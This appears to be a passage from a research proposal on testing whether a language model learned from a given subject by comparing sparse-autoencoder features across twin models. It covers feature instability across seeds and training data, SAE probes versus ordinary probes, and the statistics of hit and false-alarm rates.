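SAEs can differ a lot by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of its features appeared in none of eight other SAEs. Some of these unshared features had accurate labels, so an accurate label doesn't mean a feature will reappear in another SAE.

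Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Their SAEs were smaller, and they used a looser rule for matching features that compared only output directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Although individual unstable features differed between SAEs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE.

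Suppose a feature reappears in a fraction p of SAEs trained on one model. Five independent SAEs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is about 0.001 for p = 0.75 but 0.77 for p = 0.05. With only one SAE per model, a feature with p = 0.75 would be missing from the second model's SAE a quarter of the time even if the models were identical, and a researcher would wrongly count its absence as a correct rejection. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, which is a concern for a rare subject such as falconry.

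The detection rule could therefore require a falconry feature in at least three of five SAEs for each model. A second rule could use a small group of features, since the group may be reproducible even if the individual features aren't. Researchers should compare features between twins by the passages that activate them, because directions in separately trained models aren't comparable. A crosscoder would learn matched features directly, but it can make features that both models share look exclusive to one.

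An SAE's features also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design, only 2% of features matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction and several other standard scores were already close to the reference at the smaller token counts, so good scores don't show that the features have stopped changing.

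Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing training activations that differed from each other as much as possible. This raised auto-interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction. This method could choose different passages for each twin because it depends on their activations. A twin test should instead draw passages at random and give both SAEs the same passages in the same order.

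### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks. The SAE probes were classifiers trained on a small set of selected features, as in SAEBench's sparse-probing test. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes included. SAE probes won on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

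SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested in another language. It relied partly on a feature for mentions of living rooms and partly on one for materials in scientific experiments. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, likewise found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

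These comparisons rank methods by their accuracy on a single model. With a twin pair, the ranking might change, because high accuracy on the ablated model can count against a method. For example, an ordinary probe might reach 90% accuracy on the full model and 86% on the ablated one, while a single SAE feature might reach 80% and 55%. The feature would be better evidence that a model learned from falconry texts, even though it classifies less accurately. It is unknown whether SAEs have this advantage.

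Researchers should therefore test an ordinary probe, an SAE probe and the best single feature on the same passages. They should choose the best feature on one set of passages and score it on another, since a search through 131,000 features will find some matches by chance. They should also train a classifier on the words of the passages without using either model. If this classifier does as well as the other methods, their success doesn't depend on anything a model has learned.

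### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a method detects 18 of 20 subjects in the full models and 12 of 20 in the ablated ones. Its hit rate H is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate F is 0.60. If the probability that a new model learned a subject is π before the test, then after a detection it is

P(learned | detected) = Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

With even prior odds (π = 0.5), this is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, so a detection raises the probability by only ten points, even though the method finds nine in ten of the subjects that are present. If π is 0.1, a detection raises it to 0.14. A failure to detect is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.20. A stricter threshold that gave 14 hits and 3 false alarms would miss more subjects, but a detection would then raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.82.

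The next table shows how the uncertainty depends on the number of subjects if the two rates stay the same. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated as if all results were independent.

| Subjects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a detection (π = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.46–0.72 |
| 20 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.39–0.78 | 0.50–0.69 |
| 100 | 0.83–0.95 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.56–0.64 |

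With ten subjects, the data are compatible with a method whose detections mean nothing. With 20, they barely rule this out.

More seeds help less than more subjects, because results for one subject tend to be similar from run to run. If n subjects each have m seeds, and the results for a subject have a correlation of ρ between seeds, the effective number of independent results is

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

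Twenty subjects with five seeds each give 100 results for each rate. These are equivalent to about 33 independent results if ρ is 0.5, or about 22 if ρ is 0.9. With a single seed, researchers can't estimate ρ, so they can't tell whether the 12 false alarms would recur on the same subjects in another run.
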